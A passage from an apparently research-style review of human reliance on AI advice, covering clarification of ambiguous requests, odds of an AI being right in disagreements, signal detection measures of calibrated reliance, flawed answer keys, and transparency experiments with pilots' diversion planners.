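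The method works less well when standards are disputed than when evidence is inconclusive. A model that consistently ranks careers above family life may recommend the promotion every time. The parent then learns that the model's ranking is stable, but not whether to agree with it. A variation about "a parent who values time at home above income" might expose the assumption, if someone thinks to include it. Vardi and Sedoc suggest letting decision-makers add their own variations, which would help here. They have not yet tested whether people make better decisions when they see a certificate.

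### The same decision for different reasons

Where there is no agreed right answer, users may judge a recommendation by the reasons behind it. Suppose a recruiter and a system both favour the same applicant, the recruiter for the applicant's experience and the system for the applicant's university. If the next applicant has the same experience but attended a little-known university, the recruiter will favour that applicant and the system will not. Agreement on one decision is therefore limited evidence that the system's future recommendations will suit the user.

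Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two kinds of agreement in an experiment with 121 people in the US and the UK. Participants first completed a standard questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work. For someone whose answers put caring for others above achievement, the replies were these:

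- Same decision, same reasons: go to the party, because being there shows that you care about your friend.
- Same decision, different reasons: go to the party, because it demonstrates competence and strengthens your reputation.
- Different decision, same reasons: stay home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about such a dilemma, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own view if the argument for it starts from what they care about.

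The results also fit a simpler explanation, that participants ignored the advisers' reasons. The two advisers that recommended the same option for different reasons were about equally popular. On that explanation, 60% of choices went to the option that the person's values favoured and were split between the two advisers recommending it, while the other 40% went to the only adviser recommending the alternative. A fourth adviser, with a different decision and different reasons, could have distinguished the two explanations. The researchers had written such replies but did not show them.

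"Same decision" here means only that the adviser's decision matched the option Park and colleagues inferred the participant would favour, based on the questionnaire. They did not ask participants what they would actually do. Someone who generally puts friends first may still want to stay in before a big presentation, and the adviser with the "different" decision would then be the one that agreed with them.

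The preference did not carry over when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing their recommendations, and no adviser was clearly ahead. Participants' willingness to use any adviser varied much more clearly with the role it would play. For the same six tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close or screening job candidates, they declined every adviser 12% of the time when it would only be consulted and 38% of the time when it would act for them. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that users who welcome a system's perspective may still want to make the decision themselves.

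### Asking, offering alternatives and stating an assumption

When a request is unclear, a system can state how it has interpreted the request, ask the user what they meant, or offer alternatives. The puzzle experiment is most relevant to the first option, and the case for the other two depends largely on weighing their drawbacks.

Stating the assumption works well when a request has one likely reading and a mistake is easy to reverse. A doctor can read "This covers the chest scan from the afternoon" in a second and check it. But the doctor has to notice if the assumption is wrong. Participants in the puzzle study accepted more than half of the wrong moves even when they had a precise description of the piece.

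Asking the user is better when the possible interpretations lead to different actions, a mistake would be serious or easy to miss, and the user knows the answer. But asking takes the user's time and attention. Suppose the system guesses the right scan nine times in ten, and a summary of the wrong one wastes five minutes. Guessing then wastes an average of 30 seconds per request, so a ten-second question is worth asking. If the system guesses right 99 times in 100, the average falls to three seconds and the question becomes a nuisance. However, if the doctor might not notice the mistake and might treat the patient based on the wrong scan, the harm could be much greater than five wasted minutes.

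This calculation needs a fair estimate of how often the guess is wrong, and the puzzle study shows how unreliable a model's own estimate can be. Poelitz and colleagues suggest also using other signs, such as the number of similar candidates. A medical system could check whether the patient had more than one scan that day.

Asking the user a question achieves little if the user does not know the answer either. A doctor waiting for a test result cannot say which illness the patient has, so the system would do better to set out both treatments and explain what the test would change. Offering alternatives also works when the standard is disputed, provided that the system states which priority each one serves. For example, it could suggest the promotion if income matters most and the present job if time at home does. The user then has to compare the options and make a choice they may have hoped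 to hand over. That is reasonable for a career decision, but a dispatcher with an aircraft short of fuel may not have time to do it.

### Developers' rules for unclear requests

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A new subsection covers how models should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other context to judge what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

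*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the Spec with the old. According to Mowshowitz, the Spec says a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and, if a question is ambiguous, cover every reading where it can. It should ask for clarification when needed or offer safer alternatives, and check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. The Spec warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". For example, a model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but the user still decides whether to send it.

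A model can cover every reading in a written answer, for example by summarising both scans, but it cannot do this with most actions. An aircraft can divert to only one airport, so the model has to decide whether to ask or choose, and that decision is difficult. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

Anthropic takes a different approach in its published constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. The constitution's approach presumably leaves more to the model's judgement about when to ask a clarifying question.

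Published rules describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The models that rarely asked for clarification in the puzzle task were released before the October revision, so their behaviour is not evidence of whether the new wording makes a difference.

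## When to accept a surprising recommendation, and how to measure calibration

When a question is clear and has a right answer, a user who disagrees with the system can estimate which of them is more likely to be right, based on how often each is right in similar cases. Researchers can use the same calculation to judge whether people accept the advice they should.

### What a disagreement is worth

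Consider a choice between two answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Call the doctor's accuracy h and the system's accuracy a. Assume that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They can then disagree in only two ways. Either the system is right and the doctor is wrong, which has probability a(1 − h), or the doctor is right and the system is wrong, which has probability h(1 − a). The odds that the system is right are therefore

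a(1 − h) : h(1 − a)

Suppose the doctor is right 80% of the time and the system 90%. In 100 scans, the system will be right and the doctor wrong about 18 times, and the reverse will happen about 8 times. The system is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69%. If the system were right only 70% of the time, those counts would be 14 and 24, and it would be right in 37% of disagreements.

On these assumptions, the more accurate party is always more likely to be right, however odd its answer looks. But a system's overall accuracy overstates how much to trust it in a disagreement. The system that is 90% accurate overall is right in only 69% of the cases where the doctor disagrees, because most of its correct answers are ones the doctor agrees with.

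When a question has more than two possible answers, the system and its user can disagree and both be wrong. This might happen to a dispatcher choosing among dozens of runways. If the system is right 90% of the time and the dispatcher 80%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer, then the system is right in 64% of disagreements, the dispatcher in 29% and neither in 7%.

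To use the formula, people also need to know how accurate they are themselves, and they can misjudge this badly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles before and after seeing an AI's answer, and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. On their own, participants solved 37% of the puzzles. At those rates, when the two disagree, the AI is more than five times as likely as the participant to be right, yet participants' accuracy rose only to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answers. They may have kept so many of their own answers because they were confident in them, with an average rating of 3.66 out of 5. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting answer, which is sensible only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

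Whether to accept a recommendation depends on how likely it is to be right and on how much harm each possible mistake would do, which may differ. Suppose the system reports no tumour and the doctor thinks there is one. If the doctor wrongly accepts the advice, a cancer goes untreated, whereas wrongly rejecting it means an unnecessary test for the patient. The doctor should accept only if the odds that the system is right exceed the ratio of the first harm to the second. At 69% the odds are 2.25 to 1, so if missing the cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test, the doctor should order the test even though the system is probably right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, applies the same reasoning to checking AI-generated work and describes overreliance as a threshold for acceptance that is too lenient for the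 stakes.

### Shared errors and uneven accuracy

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A blurred scan may mislead both the doctor and the system, and a system trained on doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes.

When a doctor and a system share more errors, they disagree less often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In the example where the doctor is 80% accurate and the system 90%, independent errors would make both wrong in 2% of cases, and their shared answer would be right 97% of the time. If both were wrong in 5% of cases instead, their shared answer would be right 94% of the time. Only the system would be right in 15% of cases and only the doctor in 5%, so the system would be right in 75% of disagreements, up from 69%. The system's share rises because the additional shared errors remove the same number of cases from each group, which shrinks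 the doctor's smaller group by a larger proportion. If the doctor were more accurate than the system, the doctor's share would rise instead.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. People and the AI initially disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in roughly 62% of these disagreements (21% of all cases) and wrong in the rest (13% of all cases).

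People changed their minds too rarely. They adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. These averages imply that they were right in about 52% of disagreements. Always deferring to the AI would have made them right in 62%, and never deferring in 38%. The averages combine very different tasks, so they don't justify deferring to any particular system.

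Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Simulated on the same data, this was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It requires a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which might be practical for a hospital reading difficult scans.

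The tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person was wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. The cases that misled the AI evidently tended to mislead people too, so a colleague's agreement with the system is not fully independent evidence that the system is right.

Accuracy also varies from case to case, so an average can mislead. The planner in the earlier example was right 95% of the time in calm weather, 60% in thunderstorms and 77.5% on average. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are two candidate runways and that the dispatcher chooses correctly 80% of the time in any weather. Based on its average accuracy, the planner would be right in 46% of disagreements, but the figure is 83% in calm weather and 27% in storms. A dispatcher who knows this should usually accept a surprising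 runway in calm weather and usually reject one in a storm.

The user's accuracy also varies. A doctor who is right 80% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time about one distinctive kind of tumour. When this doctor disagrees with the 90%-accurate system about that kind of tumour, the system is right only 32% of the time.

A person can improve on the results of a more accurate system only because of this variation. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern people can learn, from random errors, which have none. If all of a system's errors were random, the user could do no better than always follow either the system or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average.

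### An explanation as evidence

An explanation gives the user something to check. If the system highlights the part of a scan it classified as a tumour, the doctor can look there for signs of one. The result is evidence about whether the advice is right, and its strength depends on how much more often right advice passes the check than wrong advice does.

Suppose the explanations from the earlier system, which is right in 69% of disagreements, pass the doctor's check 90% of the time when the advice is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. In 100 disagreements, the advice is right in about 69, and the explanation passes in 62 of these. It also passes in 9 of the 31 cases where the advice is wrong. The advice is therefore right in 62 of the 71 cases where the explanation passes, or 87%, but in only 24% of the cases where it fails.

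This is Bayes' rule, which says to multiply the odds before the check by a likelihood ratio:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate when right ÷ pass rate when wrong)

Here the ratio is 90 ÷ 30, or 3, which raises the odds from 2.25 to 6.75. If the explanation were convincing 90% of the time whether or not the advice was right, the ratio would be 1, and the doctor should be no more willing to accept the advice than before. An explanation that seldom convinces can be better evidence, when it does convince, than one that usually convinces. If it were convincing in 30% of right cases and 3% of wrong ones, the ratio would be 10, and finding it convincing would raise the probability that the advice is right from 69% to 96%.

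People sometimes rely on cues that carry no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each participant saw recommendations from GPT-5.1, a language model, based on each car's photographs and specifications together. Half the participants also saw two separate assessments, one from the photographs alone and one from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the main recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Agreement in this experiment was therefore no evidence that the recommendation was right, but participants who saw it followed the recommendation more often. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions.

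In ordinary use, a recommendation is probably more reliable when two sources support it, so the participants' response to agreement was understandable. Their response to disagreement is harder to defend, because if agreement is a reason for more confidence in a recommendation, disagreement must be a reason for less.

### Sensitivity and response bias

An explanation can change how often people accept advice by helping them tell right advice from wrong, or it can make them more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately.

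Let H be the proportion of right recommendations that a user accepts (the hit rate) and F the proportion of wrong ones (the false-alarm rate). The theory assumes that each recommendation makes an impression of being more or less sound. Right recommendations tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The user accepts whatever falls above some threshold. Two numbers then describe the user's behaviour:

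- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and it is zero for a user who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Response bias is the position of the threshold, which is negative if the user is generally ready to accept advice and positive if the user is generally reluctant.

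Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations, each between two options, and 150 are right and 50 wrong. Without explanations, users accept 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Explanation A raises these rates to 90% and 70%, while Explanation B changes them to 80% and 20%.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 105 of 150 | 135 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
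| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Correct final decisions | 135 (67.5%) | 150 (75%) | 160 (80%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.14 | −0.90 | 0.00 |

Explanation A raises accuracy by 7.5 percentage points because users accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, and most are right. Users are no better at telling right advice from wrong, yet explanation A would look successful in a study that measured only accuracy. They would be just as accurate if they accepted all 200 recommendations without reading them. The number of wrong recommendations they accept also rises from 20 to 35. If accepting a wrong recommendation is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one, explanation A does more harm than good. Explanation B improves accuracy and sensitivity and halves the number of wrong recommendations users accept.

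The used-car experiment produced something like explanation A. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, participants who saw only the overall recommendation accepted 67.8% of right advice and rejected 43.8% of wrong advice. Those who also saw the separate assessments, and explanations of all three, accepted 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. Their accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 61.8% in the first group. By the formulas above, sensitivity was very low in both groups, at about 0.31 in the first and 0.38 in the second, while bias was −0.31 and −0.56. The researchers found no detectable difference between the display's effects on right and wrong advice. The system was right 75% of the time, so even the better group would have been more accurate if it had accepted every recommendation.

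Other results resemble explanation B. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones, and when it was wrong they found the right answer themselves 27.5% of the time. Among people who also saw explanations written by a language model, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% without explanations. This was the only group to beat the AI's 60%. It had just 20 members, but the difference was large. The sensitivity formula does not apply directly here, because someone who rejects a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question may choose another wrong one.

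Sensitivity is hard to measure for one person. Someone who sees 16 recommendations from a system that is right 75% of the time sees only four wrong ones. If they reject all four, F is zero and z(F) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the common remedy of adding one half to the number accepted and one to the total, so that 0 out of 4 becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. Sensitivity can then be calculated, but four cases are still too few to be informative, so the paper also advises estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

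### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

A more basic problem is that people can appear sensitive to the quality of advice without looking at it. In a two-way choice, a doctor who ignores the system and is right 80% of the time will agree with 80% of its right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones, assuming the doctor's errors are independent of the system's. Explanation B gives the same figures. A researcher who sees only the final decisions therefore cannot distinguish someone who judges advice carefully from a competent person who never reads it.

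Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants to decide twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. They set aside the cases where the first decision already matched the advice, because nothing in those cases shows whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. From the rest they calculate two proportions:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the proportion in which they switched to the right answer.
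- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the proportion in which they kept the right answer.

The doctor who ignores the system scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, while someone who always defers to it scores the reverse. Scoring 100% on both would require resolving every such disagreement correctly. Schemmer and colleagues consider this unattainable in practice because nobody can detect random errors.

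In a two-way choice, these measures can be expressed in terms of signal detection. If researchers count only disagreements, the hit rate is relative AI reliance and the false-alarm rate is one minus relative self-reliance. Berger and colleagues report averages of 34% for relative AI reliance and 80% for relative self-reliance. These correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a response bias of 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and too reluctant to change their minds. The two faults call for different remedies. In one of the datasets, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so accepting more advice would have helped them a great deal.

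Researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge hotel reviews. Relative AI reliance was higher among those who saw explanations highlighting the words that had most influenced the system, though the result was only just statistically significant. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, by somewhere between 1% and 25%.

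Asking people to decide first makes them think about the case before they see the advice, which many users would not otherwise do. So results from these experiments may not carry over to software that displays its recommendation as soon as the user opens a file.

### What questionnaires, agreement and switching miss

Many studies use simpler measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of them, while ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight reported the agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the proportion of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the proportion of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer.

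Neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was right. In the example with 200 recommendations, the agreement fraction is 62.5% without explanations, 85% with explanation A and 65% with explanation B. This makes A look very effective and B seem to have almost no effect, even though B is far better.

The switch fraction can mislead in the same way. Suppose two recruiters each disagree with a system 100 times, and the system is right in 60 of those cases. Each recruiter switches to the system's answer 50 times, so both have a switch fraction of 50%. The first switches in 45 of the cases where the system is right and 5 where it is wrong, and ends up right in 80 of the 100 cases. The second switches in 30 where the system is right and 20 where it is wrong, and ends up right in 50, the number expected from choosing at random.

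Questionnaires measure behaviour less directly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425, or about 18% of the variation). People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less willingness to rely on the system, while those who made more use of its explanations tended to report more. A fall in questionnaire scores might therefore mean that users have begun to check the evidence. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express great trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Questionnaires can still show whether people understand a display or find it tiring, which decisions alone do not reveal.

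Researchers also classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a recruiter wrongly decides to reject an applicant, the system then recommends rejection too, and the recruiter keeps the decision. Raees and Papangelis describe three ways to classify this. The view they call traditional counts it as overreliance, because the final decision matches wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues' approach leaves it out. A third approach, based on whether technology dominates the user's decisions, classes it as "detrimental reliance". Two studies could therefore report different rates of overreliance from identical data, so comparing their rates means little unless they used the same definition.

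### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures, apart from questionnaires and the agreement and switch fractions, assume that the researcher knows which advice was right. But the researcher's answer can be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with the solutions written by the experts who contributed the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, though the researchers at first thought it had got several of these wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

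A physicist who accepted those answers before the correction would have counted as overreliant, and one who rejected them would have received credit for catching an error. The disagreement formula applies to answer keys as well as users. If a system is right 98% of the time and the key 95%, and their errors are independent, the system is right in about 72% of the cases where they differ.

An audit of six physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem is widespread. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by AI models and attributed only 19 to the models. Another 95 were grading errors, often because software had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. The other 194 involved a defective question or reference solution. Some questions were ambiguous in ways that also cause trouble for users,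 including one that omitted a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. Because the audit concentrated on questions that a leading model had apparently failed, it does not show that most answer keys are wrong, only that a key is worth checking when a strong system disagrees with it.

Errors in the key can distort measures of calibration considerably. Suppose 10 of the 50 "wrong" recommendations in the earlier example are right, and users accept 80% of recommendations that are truly right and 20% of those that are truly wrong, as with explanation B. They will accept 8 of the 10 mislabelled recommendations and 8 of the other 40. The measured false-alarm rate will be 32% and the measured sensitivity about 1.31, when the true figures are 20% and 1.68, because the 8 mislabelled recommendations that users rightly accepted will count as overreliance.

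Errors in the key can also inflate users' scores if the people who made it share the users' habits, because both can then make the same mistakes. This may have happened in Hunsicker and colleagues' study, where psychology students supplied the reference ratings for the job applicants. Having experts judge cases again without seeing the key can partly correct the problem. They should review some cases where the system and the key agree as well as those where they differ, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise the system's score but never lower it.

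Outside experiments, there is often no answer key. A dispatcher who rejects the planner's recommended airport and has the aircraft land safely at another never finds out whether the recommended one would have been better. A recruiter sees how the people they hired perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed. Raees and Papangelis note that most existing measures were designed for questions with a fixed right answer, and that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for generative AI, whose output often has none. For advice on whether to take a promotion, neither a nor h has an agreed value, so researchers would have to define good advice before they could measure whether anyone relied on it appropriately.

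## How transparency changes checking, acceptance and rejection

The planner could show the dispatcher many things besides the 55% on the screen. More information might help the dispatcher check the recommendation, or it might persuade them to skip the check. Acceptance can rise in either case, so to tell the two apart, researchers must record what users look at as well as what they decide, and must include some wrong advice.

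### What a system can disclose

Lee and See's terms purpose, process and performance can also serve as a list of things to disclose. The planner's purpose is to find the runway that an aircraft can reach and land on with the least risk, whether or not there is a hospital nearby. Its process is to estimate the risks of the flight there, the approach and the landing, and combine them. Its performance record would show how often aircraft landed at the first attempt when it gave them a 55% chance of doing so, and whether its forecasts are worse in storms.

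Jessie Chen and colleagues propose a scheme called situation-awareness-based agent transparency, whose three levels are the three things they think a user might want to know. It builds on Mica Endsley's theory that people become aware of a situation by noticing its elements, working out what they mean together and predicting what will happen next.

| Level | Question | What the planner might show |
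|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing? | The recommended airport, runway and route |
| 2 | Why? | A storm blocks the way to the nearest airport, and the crosswind here is strong but within limits |
| 3 | What should the user expect next? | A 55% chance of landing at the first attempt, and otherwise a go-around |

The two schemes overlap, but the three levels have no obvious place for a track record. A forecast of 55% concerns a single landing, so a dispatcher deciding whether to believe it needs to know how such forecasts have turned out before.

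Researchers also add the levels in different orders. NASA's experiments added the forecast first and then the reasons. A series of Australian experiments put reasons at the middle level. Their top level showed how weather and other conditions had changed each score, which could equally count as more reasons.

### Twelve pilots and 432 diversions

In the flight-planner experiment, Sadler and colleagues had 12 airline pilots work through six simulated emergencies over Colorado and neighbouring states. All but one had at least 10,000 hours of flying experience. In each emergency, the pilot had to find a landing site for each of six aircraft under time pressure, for a total of 432 diversions. The planner's best option had an 80% to 100% chance of a successful landing at the first attempt for half of the aircraft, and a 40% to 65% chance for the other half.

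Each pilot handled two emergencies with each of three versions of the display. The baseline version showed the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance. The second added the chance of success, and the third added reasons as well. With all three, pilots could check the source weather and charts or ask about other runways.

Pilots' trust, measured by a seven-item questionnaire, was lowest with the baseline display and highest when they saw the reasons. Their behaviour also changed, according to the system's logs.

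| | Baseline | Chance of success shown, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the source data, low-risk aircraft | 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the source data, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at alternatives, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at alternatives, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

The overall fall in checking was statistically significant, and so was the fall in searching for alternatives to low-risk recommendations. Showing the chance of success seems to have caused nearly all the change. Adding reasons made so little further difference that Sadler and colleagues conclude the reasons played little or no part in pilots' decisions to check or search.

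The estimate also helped pilots decide where to spend their limited time. With the baseline display, they looked for alternatives equally often whether the aircraft had a good option or a poor one. Once they could see the estimate, they searched half as often when the aircraft had a good option and kept searching when it had a poor one.

The evidence that transparency increases acceptance is weaker than Sadler and colleagues suggest. They write in their abstract and conclusion that agreement with the planner rose with transparency, but the effect was not significant in their test (p > 0.10). With only 12 pilots, and agreement already between 73% and 95%, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. However, not all the data show agreement rising with transparency. Five pilots followed every high-risk recommendation with the baseline display, six when they saw the chance of success,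 and only two when they also saw reasons.

Pilots agreed less often when the risk was higher, accepting 79% to 95% of low-risk recommendations and 73% to 86% of high-risk ones, depending on the display. No runway scored better than the recommended one in the planner's calculations, so each rejection either added risk or reflected a factor the planner left out, such as whether the airport had services for the pilot's airline.

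### Believing the estimate but not the search

A dispatcher who reads "55%" next to a recommended runway is asked to believe both that the chance of landing there is 55% and that no other runway within range offers a better chance. The dispatcher can check the estimate by opening the weather report and charts for that airport, but has to look at other airports to check that the runway is the best option.

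When pilots saw a poor estimate, they looked for another runway three times out of four, but mostly did not check the data behind the estimate. Sadler and colleagues suggest that the pilots trusted the planner to estimate risk but not to find the best alternative. The researchers formed this hypothesis after seeing the results and say they do not know why trust would divide this way.

The pattern may reflect how much pilots can gain from checking, rather than distrust. If the recommended runway has a 95% chance of success, another can improve on it by at most 5 percentage points, compared with 45 points if the chance is 55%. A pilot who thinks the planner is equally unlikely to have missed something in both cases therefore has up to nine times as much to gain from checking in the second.

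Some of the searching may also have been a way to compare runways, because the display presented one recommendation at a time and pilots could see the risk of another runway only by asking for it. Pilots also seem to have known little about how the planner chose. In an interview afterwards, one pilot proposed a decision method that was effectively the one the planner already used. A display that listed the next-best runways with their chances of success would help to separate these explanations. If pilots still asked about runways that were not on the list, distrust of the planner's search would be more plausible.

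### Whether less checking is a gain

On average, pilots checked the source data for about 64% of recommendations with the baseline display and about 37% when they saw the chance of success. Suppose a planner makes a mistake in 20 of every 1,000 recommendations, and pilots notice every mistake when they check the source data. Checking 64% of recommendations would catch about 13 of the mistakes, and checking 37% would catch about 7. At the lower rate, pilots would make 270 fewer checks and miss five or six more mistakes. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm the mistakes do and how pilots use the time they save, which might include helping an aircraft in worse trouble.

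The experiment's results are evidence that transparency reduces effort and increases trust. Because the planner always recommended the best option it could have found, they cannot show the drawbacks of transparency or whether trust became better calibrated.

My hypothetical figures also assume that pilots check right and wrong advice equally often.

A display can make people less likely to check the advice that most needs checking. Suppose an outdated wind report hides a new crosswind, so that a landing with a 50% chance of success appears to have a 95% chance. The aircraft looks low-risk, and when pilots could see the estimate, they checked the data for low-risk aircraft only about a third of the time. Reading the planner's reasons would not help much either, because they would be based on the same outdated report.

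Failing to use the planner can be just as dangerous. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes an earlier simulator study in which many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind. Those who made poor choices for this reason tended to crash fatally. They might have chosen differently if the display had shown them the risk.

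### When the planner did not know about the patient

Ho and colleagues tested what happens when the advice is flawed. They used slides rather than a working simulator. Their planning tool was the Emergency Landing Planner, an earlier system whose method the flight planner later incorporated. Twelve commercial pilots each ranked the diversion options in six scenarios. As in the later experiment, they saw basic information alone, with a chance of success, and with both a chance of success and reasons, though the order varied. The options appeared in random order, so pilots did not see the planner's ranking.

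In three scenarios, the pilots and the planner had the same relevant information. In the other three, the pilots had information that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's need for medical care, so the airport the planner rated safest might be the wrong choice.

The researchers measured how closely each pilot's ranking matched the planner's, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

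| | Basic information | Chance of success added | Reasons also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked information | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Pilots' rankings differed from the planner's much more when the planner lacked information, as they should have. But when the screen showed the planner's reasons, the pilots' rankings moved closer to the planner's even in these cases. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. The change was not statistically significant and could have come from differences between the scenarios, so it is only weak evidence of overreliance.

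Pilots trusted the planner significantly more when it gave reasons than when it gave only basic information, and all 12 preferred the version with reasons. Ho and colleagues conclude that sharing a system's reasoning can help people place appropriate trust in it. The questionnaire cannot establish this, because pilots completed it after each display rather than separately for the scenarios in which the planner deserved less trust.

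### Experiments in which the advice was sometimes wrong

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have tested transparency with larger groups and with advice that is wrong at a known rate. Their participants, mostly students, choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. They compare the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and ease of detection, and the importance of each factor changes from mission to mission. Conditions along the route, such as rain or traffic, can change a vehicle's scores on these factors. An aid called the Recommender makes the same comparison and suggests a vehicle, but it sometimes leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect.

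Anyone who compares the fullest display with the map can see these errors. If a storm should add 14 minutes to a journey and the Recommender has added only 10, the bar chart shows 10 minutes. If the Recommender has omitted the storm, the chart has no storm symbol. Participants learn about such errors in training. They also find out after each mission whether the advice was right, which a dispatcher seldom does.

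In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, half with a sparse display and half with the fullest one. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) compared the fullest display with a middle version that showed final scores but not how the Recommender reached them. Each of their 193 participants used a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two further experiments with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time.

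| Change from the less detailed to the fullest display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, no confidence ratings | 85% to 91% | 72% to 73% |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, with confidence ratings | 87% to 91% | 72% to 73% |
| Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | 88% to 94% | 67% to 65% with the 90% Recommender |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | 88% to 92% | No significant change |

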